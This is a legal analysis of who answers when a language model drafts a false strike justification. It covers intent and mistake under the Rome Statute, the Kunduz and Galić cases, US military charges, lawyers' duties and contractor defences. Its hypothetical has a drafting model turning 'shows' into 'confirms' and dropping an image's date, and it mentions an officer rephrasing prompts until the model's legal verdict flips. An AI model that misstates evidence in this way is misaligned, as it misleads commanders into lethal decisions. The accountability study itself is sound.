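| 8(2)(b)(i) | Intentionally directing an attack at civilians | That civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting were the object of the attack |
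| 8(2)(b)(ii) | Intentionally directing an attack at civilian objects | That the object of the attack was a civilian building and not a military objective |
| 8(2)(b)(iv) | Intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm | That the attack would harm civilians, and that the harm would be clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated |

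The commander aimed at the workshop, not the people in it, so the first charge fits poorly. The second fits the facts best, since the building was civilian. The third is harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary proportionality rule, because it includes the words "clearly" and "overall", which are not in Additional Protocol I and give the commander more latitude. It also compares the deaths with the advantage the commander anticipated, so a commander who expected to stop launcher repairs for several weeks can count that advantage even though there were no repairs to stop.

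Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge for all three crimes unless the treaty provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course. A commander who read the estimate expected civilians to die but lacked the required knowledge about the building.

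Under Article 32 of the International Criminal Court's treaty, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it negates the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A commander who honestly took the workshop for a launcher repair site did not know that it was civilian, so the second charge fails. Article 32 doesn't expressly require the mistake to be reasonable, but judges may not believe that a commander made a very unreasonable one.

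A mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime is no defence. If the commander knew that the building was a bus garage and thought the law allowed strikes on bus garages, a legal annotation to the same effect would not provide a defence. A mistake of law can matter only when it negates the mental element, or in the narrow circumstances covered by a separate article on superior orders. A drafting tool could cause a mistake of fact by misreporting the imagery, or a mistake of law by misstating the law, but as a rule only the mistake of fact gives its user a defence.

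### Who has to make the value judgment

Some crimes are defined with evaluative words, such as "severe" pain in torture. The prosecutor normally doesn't have to prove that the accused made that evaluation, so a torturer need not have thought the pain was severe. The Elements of Crimes, which the court's member states adopted to help judges apply the treaty, makes an exception for disproportionate attacks. A footnote says that "this knowledge element requires that the perpetrator make the value judgement". It adds that any evaluation of that judgment must be based on the information available to the perpetrator at the time.

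Lawyers can read this in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal if the commander only signed the model's "not excessive".

On a strict reading, the prosecutor has to prove that the commander personally concluded that the deaths would be clearly excessive and attacked anyway. A commander who signed the model's sentence without thinking never reached that conclusion and should be acquitted. This gives commanders an incentive not to think about the deaths, because an officer who weighs the two deaths, becomes uneasy and goes ahead is in more legal danger than one who signs in four seconds.

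On a looser reading, commanders make the judgment by approving the file, even if they didn't write it, and the court then tests that judgment against the information they had. If that information made it obvious that the harm would be excessive, the judges may infer that the commander knew. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the footnote's second sentence would have little effect and commanders could benefit from not thinking about the harm. But even on this reading, signing a file doesn't show that the commander knew what it said. If the model had written "clearly excessive" and the commander had approved the strike without reading the file, the commander would not have known those words were there. The text of a file is evidence of what its signer thought, but it can be poor evidence, whether it suggests that the signer knew the harm would be excessive or that they didn't.

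The court has not settled the matter. In 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russians on this charge, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but those cases have not produced a judgment on the footnote.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk that a harm will occur. It matters here because a commander who signs a doubtful draft is usually taking a risk of harm without being certain that harm will occur.

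Article 85 of Additional Protocol I lists "grave breaches", violations that states must prosecute. They include making civilians the object of an attack and launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. In both cases, the attacker must have acted "wilfully" and caused death or serious injury.

In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, while his troops sniped at and shelled civilians. The judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It excludes negligence, where a person acts without having the consequences in mind.

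The judges were less consistent when they applied this to the victims' status. They required the prosecution to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, but "should have been aware" is normally the language of negligence, which they had just ruled out. The ICTY's own summary of the case includes only "was aware". In both versions, where the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution must also show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants.

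To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the Galić judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Such an officer would probably have asked for the date of the workshop imagery. This standard applies to the attack, and prosecutors must still prove what the attacker thought. But the judges also said that some apparently disproportionate attacks may justify inferring that civilians were the real target.

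Judges at the International Criminal Court first disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for guilt, then mostly decided that it is not. In 2007 pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, read article 30 as covering someone who foresees a risk and accepts it. In 2009 other pre-trial judges, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, rejected that reading because the treaty says a consequence "will occur", not that it may. In 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case endorsed a standard of virtual certainty.

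The opening phrase of article 30, "unless otherwise provided", remains in dispute. Some lawyers argue that "intentionally" in article 8 has the same meaning as "wilfully" in the Protocol, so recklessness is still enough for attacks on civilians. The objection is that the drafters chose a different word. Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, suggests in its discussion of the related crime of attacking protected buildings that recklessness may not be enough under the Rome Statute. The argument for recklessness is even weaker for disproportionate attacks, because the provision on those attacks includes the words "in the knowledge". The ICC could therefore acquit a reckless commander whom the ICTY would have convicted.

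### Hindsight and the information available

Courts judge commanders on the information available when they decided. The rule comes from the Hostages case, which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. General Lothar Rendulic had ordered his troops to lay waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated in 1944, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The pursuit never came, and the judges thought in hindsight that the destruction had not been necessary. They acquitted Rendulic on this charge because he could honestly have concluded at the time that it was necessary, but they convicted him of other crimes.

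The rule protects the workshop commander from being judged on the later discovery that the mechanics were repairing buses. It gives less protection for missing the date of the image, because that date was already in the force's own database. Rendulic misjudged what an enemy would do next, whereas the workshop commander was wrong about evidence that the staff already had.

A lot therefore depends on what "available" means. If it covers only the pages on the commander's desk, a drafting tool that leaves out unfavorable facts also reduces the commander's risk of prosecution. If it covers everything in the database, no commander could meet the standard. The Galić test is a sensible standard between these two, because reasonable use of information includes asking ordinary questions about it, such as how old the newest picture is. The imagery analyst could have answered that question in a few seconds.

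### The tankers at Kunduz

A German case depended almost entirely on what a commander had believed. On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The trucks got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a NATO base commanded by the German colonel Georg Klein. To free the trucks, the insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel.

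The European Court of Human Rights sets out the events of that night in its judgment in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers at around 12.15 a.m. and sent back video of vehicles and many people. The informant said there were no civilians among them. The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 12.48. NATO headquarters told Klein's team that it would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy. At around 1 a.m. Klein declared "troops in contact", although no German soldier was facing the insurgents.

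Two US F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. He chose 500-pound bombs over the heavier ones the pilots recommended. During the night he had his staff call the informant at least seven times to check that only insurgents were present. The bombs fell at 1.49 a.m.

They killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, a local man. The boys were 12 and 8. Nobody has established how many people died in total, and reports range from 14 to 142. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilians, many of them children. Germany paid 5,000 dollars per person to the families of 91 people who died and to eleven who were injured, without admitting liability.

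On 12 March 2010, Germany's Federal Prosecutor General opened a criminal investigation of Klein and a sergeant who had assisted him, and closed it on 16 April. German law on war crimes punishes a disproportionate attack only if the attacker was certain that it would cause excessive civilian harm. Klein said he had expected none, and the prosecutor believed him. It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, the informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and his account matched the video. Others in the command post said they had believed this too. Since Klein had expected no civilian harm, the prosecutor did not need to decide under this offence whether the harm was excessive.

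Klein had also knowingly killed people with bombs, so the prosecutor considered murder under the ordinary criminal code. That charge failed because the prosecutor found the strike lawful under the laws of war. A Bundestag document that reproduces part of this reasoning gives a German version of the Hostages rule, under which the attacker's perspective at the time counts, not what came to light afterwards. The prosecutor added that several dozen civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage, even if Klein ought to have foreseen them. Any breach of NATO's rules of engagement was irrelevant because those rules were stricter than the law.

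Klein's reliance on the informant is open to criticism, because seven calls to one informant still amount to one source, and every answer reached Klein through the same captain. The video matched the informant's account, but it couldn't confirm that no civilians were there, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. The UN mission thought it should have been apparent that many civilians were near the trucks. In October 2011 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that Klein had made procedural mistakes, had broken some of NATO's rules, and should not have ordered a strike that could not be considered proportionate. It also found his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

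Hanan failed to get the case reopened in Germany and went to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 its judges held that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately, but they did not rule on whether the strike was lawful. They said that Klein should not have taken part in early steps of the investigation into his own conduct, including interviews and visits. But radio recordings and infrared images that nobody could have tampered with supported the finding about his belief, so the judges did not think his involvement had undermined the result. ECCHR's *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* reports that Germany had by then promoted Klein to brigadier general.

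Klein's questions left a record that helped to clear him. A false but confident draft can also be useful evidence for the person who signed it. The workshop commander may have asked nothing, but if the defence is "I believed that the imagery was recent", the file contains a sentence to that effect with the commander's approval on it.

### Choosing not to know

Wilful blindness is the usual legal doctrine for people who avoid learning something so that they can deny knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the accused must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Courts then treat the accused as having known the fact.

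A commander who leaves the file unread because the staff are usually right is not wilfully blind, since the commander doesn't suspect anything. A commander who thinks "that picture is probably ancient" and tells the analyst not to mention dates comes much closer, but only to wilful blindness about the image's age. To convict on the second charge, the court must find that the commander knew the workshop was civilian, and a commander can suspect that the picture is old while still thinking it likely that the mechanics repair launchers.

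Article 30 does not mention wilful blindness, and it is unclear whether the International Criminal Court would accept it as a substitute for knowledge. The court's judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances. An earlier ICTY judgment, which the Galić judges quoted, referred to attacks when "it was impossible not to know" that the targets were civilian. That phrase describes an inference that the attacker knew. If the standard is virtual certainty, someone who had a strong suspicion but deliberately avoided confirming it may not meet that standard.

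### Charges under US military law

The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court and rejects its authority over US personnel, so a US commander would more likely face charges under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Three offences in the code could apply to signing a faulty justification.

| Offence | Mental element | Obstacle in the workshop case |
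|---|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty (article 92) | The commander knew or reasonably should have known of a duty, and failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. | The prosecutor has to identify a duty to read the file or check the imagery. |
| Negligent homicide (article 134) | Simple negligence: the commander did not take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken. No intent to kill is necessary. | The killing must have been unlawful, and the negligence must have caused it. |
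| False official statement (article 107) | The commander knew that the statement was false and intended to deceive. | A commander who believed the draft, or never read it, did not know that it was false. |

Negligent homicide looks like the easiest of these charges to prove, because it requires only carelessness. But killing in accordance with the laws of war is lawful, so the prosecutor would first have to show that the strike violated them. The charge also requires that the conduct harmed discipline or discredited the forces. A mistake is a weaker defence here than in The Hague. In a US court-martial, an honest mistake defeats a charge that requires actual knowledge, but the mistake must also be reasonable to defeat a charge of negligence.

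Dereliction is the most practical charge, and it depends on what duties the commander had. A duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or military custom. If none of these requires an approving commander to read more than a summary, one who read only the summary may not have failed in any duty.

An army could change a commander's legal position by adding one sentence to the approval page: "I have read this file and asked for the date of the newest evidence." A commander who signs that sentence knows whether it is true. Signing it when it is false, with intent to mislead a superior or an investigator, is making a false official statement, even if the commander believed everything the file said about the workshop.

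### Five commanders and one file

In the five versions below, the draft is the same, the mechanics repair buses, and two civilians die. Only the commander's state of mind and the warnings on file differ.

| Version | International Criminal Court | A court that accepts recklessness | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the file and reasonably believed it | No crime | No crime | Probably no offence |
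| 2. Did not read it | No crime, unless the court accepts wilful blindness | Doubtful without some awareness of the risk | Dereliction, if there was a duty to read |
| 3. Overrode a warning about stale data | Probably no crime | Possible | Dereliction likely, negligent homicide arguable |
| 4. Knew that such drafts were often wrong | Probably no crime | Possible | Dereliction likely, negligent homicide arguable |
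| 5. Had a model's answer on file that the strike was unlawful | Depends on what the commander read and believed | Possible if the commander read it and ignored the reasons | As in version 3 if the commander read it |

The first commander made a mistake of fact. For the US negligence offences, that is a defence only if the belief was reasonable, which depends on the rest of the file. If the image's date appeared two pages after the claim that it was recent, a careful reader should have noticed the conflict. If the date appeared nowhere and the tool had a good record, most officers would have believed the claim.

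The second commander, who didn't read the file, has an even better defence in The Hague. This commander may not have known that the staff expected two deaths, so the prosecutor can't prove even the part of the knowledge element that is easy to prove against a commander who read the file. Negligent homicide would also be hard to prove. Had the commander read the file, they would have read that recent imagery confirmed no civilian use, and the strike would probably have gone ahead. The prosecutor would have to argue that a careful reader would also have asked a question.

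The third commander cannot claim ignorance that the data was old. Suppose the software displayed "newest imagery: 14 months" and the commander clicked past it, much as officers reportedly ignored warnings before the strike on the school in Minab. Knowing that the evidence was weak is still different from being virtually certain that the workshop was civilian. For a court that accepts recklessness, the reason for the override would matter. A commander who expected the launchers to fire within the hour had a stronger reason to take the risk than one who just wanted to clear the queue. If the software puts the same warning on four files out of five, the commander may have stopped noticing it, which looks more like negligence.

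The fourth commander knew about drafts in general. Suppose one draft in ten overstates its evidence. A 10% chance that a particular file does so is far from virtual certainty, and even a bad draft may describe a real military target. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 files overstates its evidence is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. After approving 50 strikes, the commander could be nearly certain of having relied on a false statement without knowing which strike it affected.

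Knowing the software's error rate would probably not satisfy article 30, because war crimes law requires knowledge about a particular attack. No court seems to have ruled on this in a case about drafting software. Knowing the rate matters more where recklessness or negligence is enough, because the commander accepted a known risk of error and could have reduced it by having someone check the dates. Skipping that check becomes harder to defend as the error rate rises and the check gets easier.

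### A model's answer that the strike is unlawful

A model's legal objection to a strike became news in December 2025. That September, US forces had attacked a boat in the Caribbean suspected of carrying drugs, then killed two survivors with a second strike. When the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform, a user asked about an almost identical hypothetical in which a commander orders a missile fired at a suspected drug boat, then orders another to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage.

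Wilkins reports in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that the chatbot said several of these actions would clearly violate Pentagon policy and the law of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it. The first evidence was an anonymous screenshot on Reddit, but Straight Arrow News found a military source with access to the platform who had received a similar answer.

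Patrice (2025), in *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform*, thought the model had got the law right. An expert in Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* also considered the second strike clearly illegal, whatever legal advice anyone gave at the time. PBS's *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* reports that the White House called the strike lawful self-defence.

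The platform's answer came three months too late to affect the decision. But The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley sought advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, before ordering the second strike.

The boat was also an easy question for a model. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The user described the survivors as clinging to wreckage and mentioned no threat from them that could support a claim of self-defence. The workshop is a harder question because someone must weigh two deaths against several weeks of launcher repairs, on doubtful evidence. A model might answer "lawful" or "unlawful" depending on how the officer phrased the request, or its answer might vary when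 the same request is repeated.

Suppose a staff officer asked a model before the workshop strike whether the strike would be lawful, and the model's answer, "no", is in the file. If the commander never saw that answer, it proves little about the commander's state of mind. Even if the commander read it and disagreed, it doesn't prove knowledge of a crime, because under the footnote in the Elements of Crimes the value judgment that counts is the commander's own. A "yes" from the model would not have given the commander a defence under article 32 either.

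The model's reasons matter more than its verdict. Suppose the model wrote that the strike would be unlawful because the only evidence of military use was a single source and an image 14 months old. A commander who read that can no longer claim to have thought the imagery was recent, so the case becomes much like that of the overridden warning. If the model wrote only "unlawful", the commander learned no new facts but still had a reason to ask somebody why.

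The officer's other requests would also be relevant. If the officer asked the same question ten times and got seven answers of "lawful" and three of "unlawful", a single "unlawful" answer is weak evidence. If the first answer was "unlawful" and the officer kept rephrasing the question until the answer changed, it looks as though somebody suspected the truth and avoided it. Proving this against the commander would require evidence that the commander ordered the repeated attempts or knew about them.

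It is unsettled whether an objection in a model's output puts a commander on notice as a judge advocate's objection would. The defence would argue that chatbots produce false statements and that no officer has to take their output seriously. That argument will be weak if the commander had approved forty earlier strikes based on the same model's drafts and treated the model as unreliable only when its output contained an objection to the next strike.

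## Who besides the commander answers for the text?

A commander who honestly believed the draft has probably committed no crime by approving the workshop strike. But a staff officer prompted the model and forwarded its text, a judge advocate endorsed the annotation, superiors chose the tool and the pace of the campaign, and companies built the software.

### The staff officer

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) gives users "sole responsibility for their input and acceptance of output". Taken literally, "sole" would make the captain who prompted the model alone responsible for the false sentence about imagery. In practice, the guidance stops the captain from blaming the tool, but as a policy on using software, it can't cancel a commander's duties under the law of war.

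The captain may also have duties under article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Governments have differed over how junior an officer can be and still have these duties. Switzerland joined the protocol on the condition that they applied only to commanders of a battalion or larger unit, and dropped the condition in 2005.

A captain who forwarded the draft without reading it could face the same military charges as the commander, but prosecutors would run into the same obstacles, and a reprimand is more likely.

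It would be much more serious if the captain left the sentence in to get the strike approved, knowing that the mechanics repaired buses. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent. The captain could be guilty of attacking a civilian building even though the commander who ordered the strike was not.

### The judge advocate

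A judge advocate has a lawyer's professional duties as well as an officer's. The U.S. Army's *Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* (2025), adapted from the American Bar Association's model rules, treat keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology as part of competence. The Army's rules also apply to paralegals and other staff in a legal office, one of whom may have prompted the model for the annotation.

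The American Bar Association applied its model rules to language models in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. A lawyer may start from a model's draft but may not rely on the tool alone for work that requires professional judgment, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is only advisory, but Army instructors teach it. *Legal Ethics & Artificial Intelligence in Our Dual Profession* (Cranston, 2026) lists the opinion's duties alongside an Army policy memo that requires human review, holds supervisors responsible and calls for lawyers to understand a tool's limits.

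For the workshop, a competent lawyer would confirm that the draft states the proportionality rule correctly and also ask how anyone knows what the building is used for now. A lawyer who initials the paragraph without asking has probably fallen short of the duty of competence, even if the strike turns out to be lawful.

Lawyers must give their clients independent and candid advice, although the strictest rule on candour covers what they tell courts, not commanders. Under Opinion 512, they should tell a client when a model's output will influence a significant decision. A strike expected to kill two people is surely significant, so the judge advocate should tell the commander that a model drafted the paragraph on proportionality, and whether anyone has independently weighed the expected deaths.

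Supervisors have to set rules for using the tool and make reasonable efforts to see that their lawyers follow them. If a senior judge advocate assigns a junior one forty annotations a night and leaves no time to review them, the senior officer may be more at fault.

The Army can impose administrative sanctions on a lawyer who breaks these rules and refer the case to the authority that licensed the lawyer. The same conduct may also be an offence under military law, though a breach of the rules is not in itself the crime of disobeying a regulation. Lawyers have also committed war crimes by drafting documents. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, the German high command's chief lawyer, partly for helping to write an order that let troops shoot suspected civilians without trial. His case is very different from that of a lawyer who overlooks the date of a picture, because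 Lehmann knew what the order was for.

A lawyer's signature on a court filing has a clearer meaning than a judge advocate's initials on a legal annotation. *AI Use in Filings Before the Court*, a notice from the clerk of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reminds lawyers that by signing a filing they certify that they have reviewed it for truthfulness and accuracy. No comparable published rule appears to cover the judge advocate's initials.

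A lawyer may also be at fault for refusing to use a model. DeLaCerda suggests in *Large Language Models* that as the tools improve, lawyers will have to consider whether avoiding them breaches the duty of competence. For example, if software reliably caught old imagery, a lawyer who chose not to run it would have a weaker excuse for overlooking an image's date.

These duties are only useful if lawyers can object without ruining their careers. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) urges Congress to insulate them from improper political pressure. In March 2026, during the Iran campaign, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of military legal work in the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey quote Hegseth as calling safety and legal practices "operational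 risks". A judge advocate who wants to delay the workshop strike to get a new picture may reasonably wonder how superiors will react.

### Superiors who chose the tool and the pace

Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for only some of their subordinates' crimes. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that forces under the superior's effective control committed a crime, that the superior knew or should have known about it, and that the superior failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished. The prosecutor must also prove that the crime resulted from the superior's failure to control those forces properly.

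The general above the approving commander can be held to a lower standard than the commander, "should have known." But that standard helps the prosecutor only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the commander honestly believed that the imagery was recent, there may be no crime for the general to answer for. The model can't count as the subordinate who committed one, because a program can't commit a war crime.

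Additional Protocol I is broader because article 86 covers breaches of the treaty even when they aren't crimes. A superior who had information that a subordinate was about to commit a breach, and didn't take feasible steps to stop it, may face criminal or disciplinary responsibility. Under article 87, states must require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to ensure that their troops know the rules. A general who learns that officers keep breaching article 57 by approving files with old imagery, and does nothing, may therefore deserve discipline even if nobody has committed a war crime. In the US forces, the likely charge would again be dereliction.

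Test results can provide this kind of warning. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are for image recognition, but a superior who saw similar results for a drafting tool and fielded it anyway could hardly claim to be surprised by its errors.

A superior who sets the pace of strikes may also be among those who "plan or decide upon" attacks, and so have duties under article 57 even if no one else commits a crime. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard when it makes more precautions feasible. Their argument is persuasive here because an army with software that can help find 1,000 targets in a day can also use software to check the date of a photograph.

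### The developer and the integrator

Different companies may have contributed to the workshop error. The integrator, which connects the model to the military's data, built the search tool that dropped the date. It also built the form with a box for current civilian activity. The developer supplied the model that changed "shows" to "confirms".

Both companies' contractual duties are to their customers. Under the US government's standard clause for commercial purchases, the seller guarantees that a product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but isn't liable for consequential damage from a defect unless an express warranty covers it. Agreements for experimental AI tools may have different terms, which the Pentagon rarely publishes. Under any of these terms, the government may have a claim for breach, but the families of the people killed in the workshop probably don't.

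The families could try suing over a defective product, but US law gives military contractors two strong defences. One comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the father of a drowned Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
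- The equipment met those specifications.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

If the Pentagon specified the search tool and the form, the integrator could use this defence, unless it knew that searches lost dates and did not disclose it. The developer of a general-purpose model would have more trouble, because an off-the-shelf model looks similar to the justices' example of stock helicopters that the government orders by model number. The defence does not apply in that example because the government made no particular decision about the hatch.

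The other defence applies to harm caused in combat. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, because its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing. Families sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The statute that lets people sue the US government excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and the judges extended this protection to the suppliers. Courts have since disagreed about contractors who depart from military instructions, but a company whose software did what the military asked would have a strong defence.

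Criminal charges are even less likely. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and it can generally convict an engineer of aiding a war crime only if the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

### The state

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims of Flight 655. The payment settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, and the United States did not admit liability. No officer had faced a court-martial, and the settlement did not require finding one guilty.

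Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it accepted nearly identical wording in the Hague Convention of 1907. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and it must then make full reparation. Nobody has to prove that an official was at fault unless the obligation itself requires fault.

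This suits the workshop because no one person made all the mistakes. The captain didn't read the draft, the judge advocate didn't ask about the picture, and the search tool dropped the date. Together these look like a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target. The state also buys the tools and decides how many reviewers to employ, so it can fix problems that a captain can't.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *War Torts* (2016). Such weapons can cause serious unlawful harm without anyone acting wilfully, so Crootof wants states to be liable for it. A drafting tool can also contribute to unlawful harm without anyone acting wilfully.

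However, state responsibility has its own gaps. Article 57 requires only feasible checks, so a reasonable mistake may not breach it, in which case the state owes nothing. Victims can rarely take a foreign state to court. Governments often prefer voluntary payments, as Germany did after Kunduz. Compensation from the treasury may not make the next captain more careful, which is a good reason to keep individual discipline as well.

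### Gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers disagree about whether machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, which the makers and users of learning machines often can't. He called the result a "responsibility gap". In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that neither the programmer nor the commander controls what such a weapon attacks, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Because he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

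With decision tools, a person still decides whether to strike, so a common reply is that they leave no gap in responsibility. An autonomous weapon can choose a target after its commander has lost control of it, but the model's draft does nothing until someone acts on it, and the commander can read, question or refuse it. Reading it doesn't reveal the missing date, however, so the commander had full control over the strike without knowing how weak the evidence was.

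According to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), criminal liability becomes "legally ambiguous" if people rubber-stamp a target that an AI system recommends. But it is fairly clear that a prosecutor may charge the person who approved the strike, and that the charge will often fail because that person lacked the required knowledge. So someone must answer for the strike, even though it may be that no one is guilty of a crime.

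That gap existed before language models, since several careless officers could already cause a disaster without any of them committing a crime. Models widen it by removing one of the people who might have been at fault. An investigator could ask whether an analyst who wrote "recent imagery" had been careless or dishonest, but if a model wrote the phrase, the most anyone has done is fail to notice that it was wrong.

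In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

The captain with "sole responsibility" for the model's output and a commander with 43 seconds per file are both clearly at risk of becoming crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. But a commander with half an hour, an imagery analyst in the next room and the power to refuse is not one. Blame should depend on whether the person could have discovered how old the picture was and acted on it in the time available.

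### Naming an accountable commander

Some members of Congress want to settle in advance who must answer for a strike. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It would require the secretary of defense to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to selecting the target.

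The designated commander would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon system. This may not be the officer who approved the workshop strike. Naming a general would help avoid a crumple zone, because a general can slow the campaign or withdraw the tool. But the general could be accountable for a "class" of 1,000 strikes without opening the files. The section that creates the role does not attach a crime or penalty to it, so a prosecutor would still have to prove what the general knew.

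It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a drafting tool. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action, among other things, and a program that drafts text is not obviously part of a weapon system.

Some of these ideas may become law through the annual defence authorisation bill. According to Just Security, the Senate version would require regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command. The House version would update Pentagon policy for AI systems that "materially influence" decisions about force, which describes a drafting tool much better than the Senate wording does. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

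A separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, covers any use of force involving an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in July. The bill would require the military to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target using a source that was not exclusively AI-generated, a requirement that the 14-month-old photograph in the workshop file could meet.

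## Do machine-drafted records help or hinder later investigations?

Naming the people accountable for a strike is of little use unless someone can find out what they did. Investigators often start weeks or months later, with the strike file and the memories of tired people. They want to know what the staff and the commander knew, when each learned it, and why the commander approved the strike.

In the workshop case, the imagery analyst's entry includes the date of the picture, but the finished file has only the phrase "recent imagery". An investigator who has only that file can't tell at which stage the date was dropped. The commander's reasons are even harder to recover, because the sentence on proportionality may have persuaded the commander, or the commander may have skipped it.

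Four strikes illustrate which records help later investigations. Three happened before US forces used language models in targeting, and there is no public evidence that a model wrote any part of the file on the fourth.

### Kunduz, Kabul and Hawija

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. (The 2009 strike on the fuel tankers near the city was a separate attack.) The crew meant to hit a building about 400 metres away that they believed the Taliban held. A redacted investigation, published by US Central Command in April 2016, found that the aircraft had taken off early without the usual briefing and that its data link had failed. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the aiming system pointed at an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit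 the description. About a minute before firing, they sent headquarters that building's coordinates. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but nobody at headquarters realised in time that the coordinates were the hospital's.

Investigators could tell from the coordinates how the crew hit the wrong building. A target package could not have explained the error, because nobody had proposed the hospital as a target. The records were less useful for assigning blame. The military disciplined 16 people but said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. That conclusion depended partly on what the people involved told investigators, and outsiders cannot easily test it because of the redactions. MSF asked for an independent inquiry but never got one.

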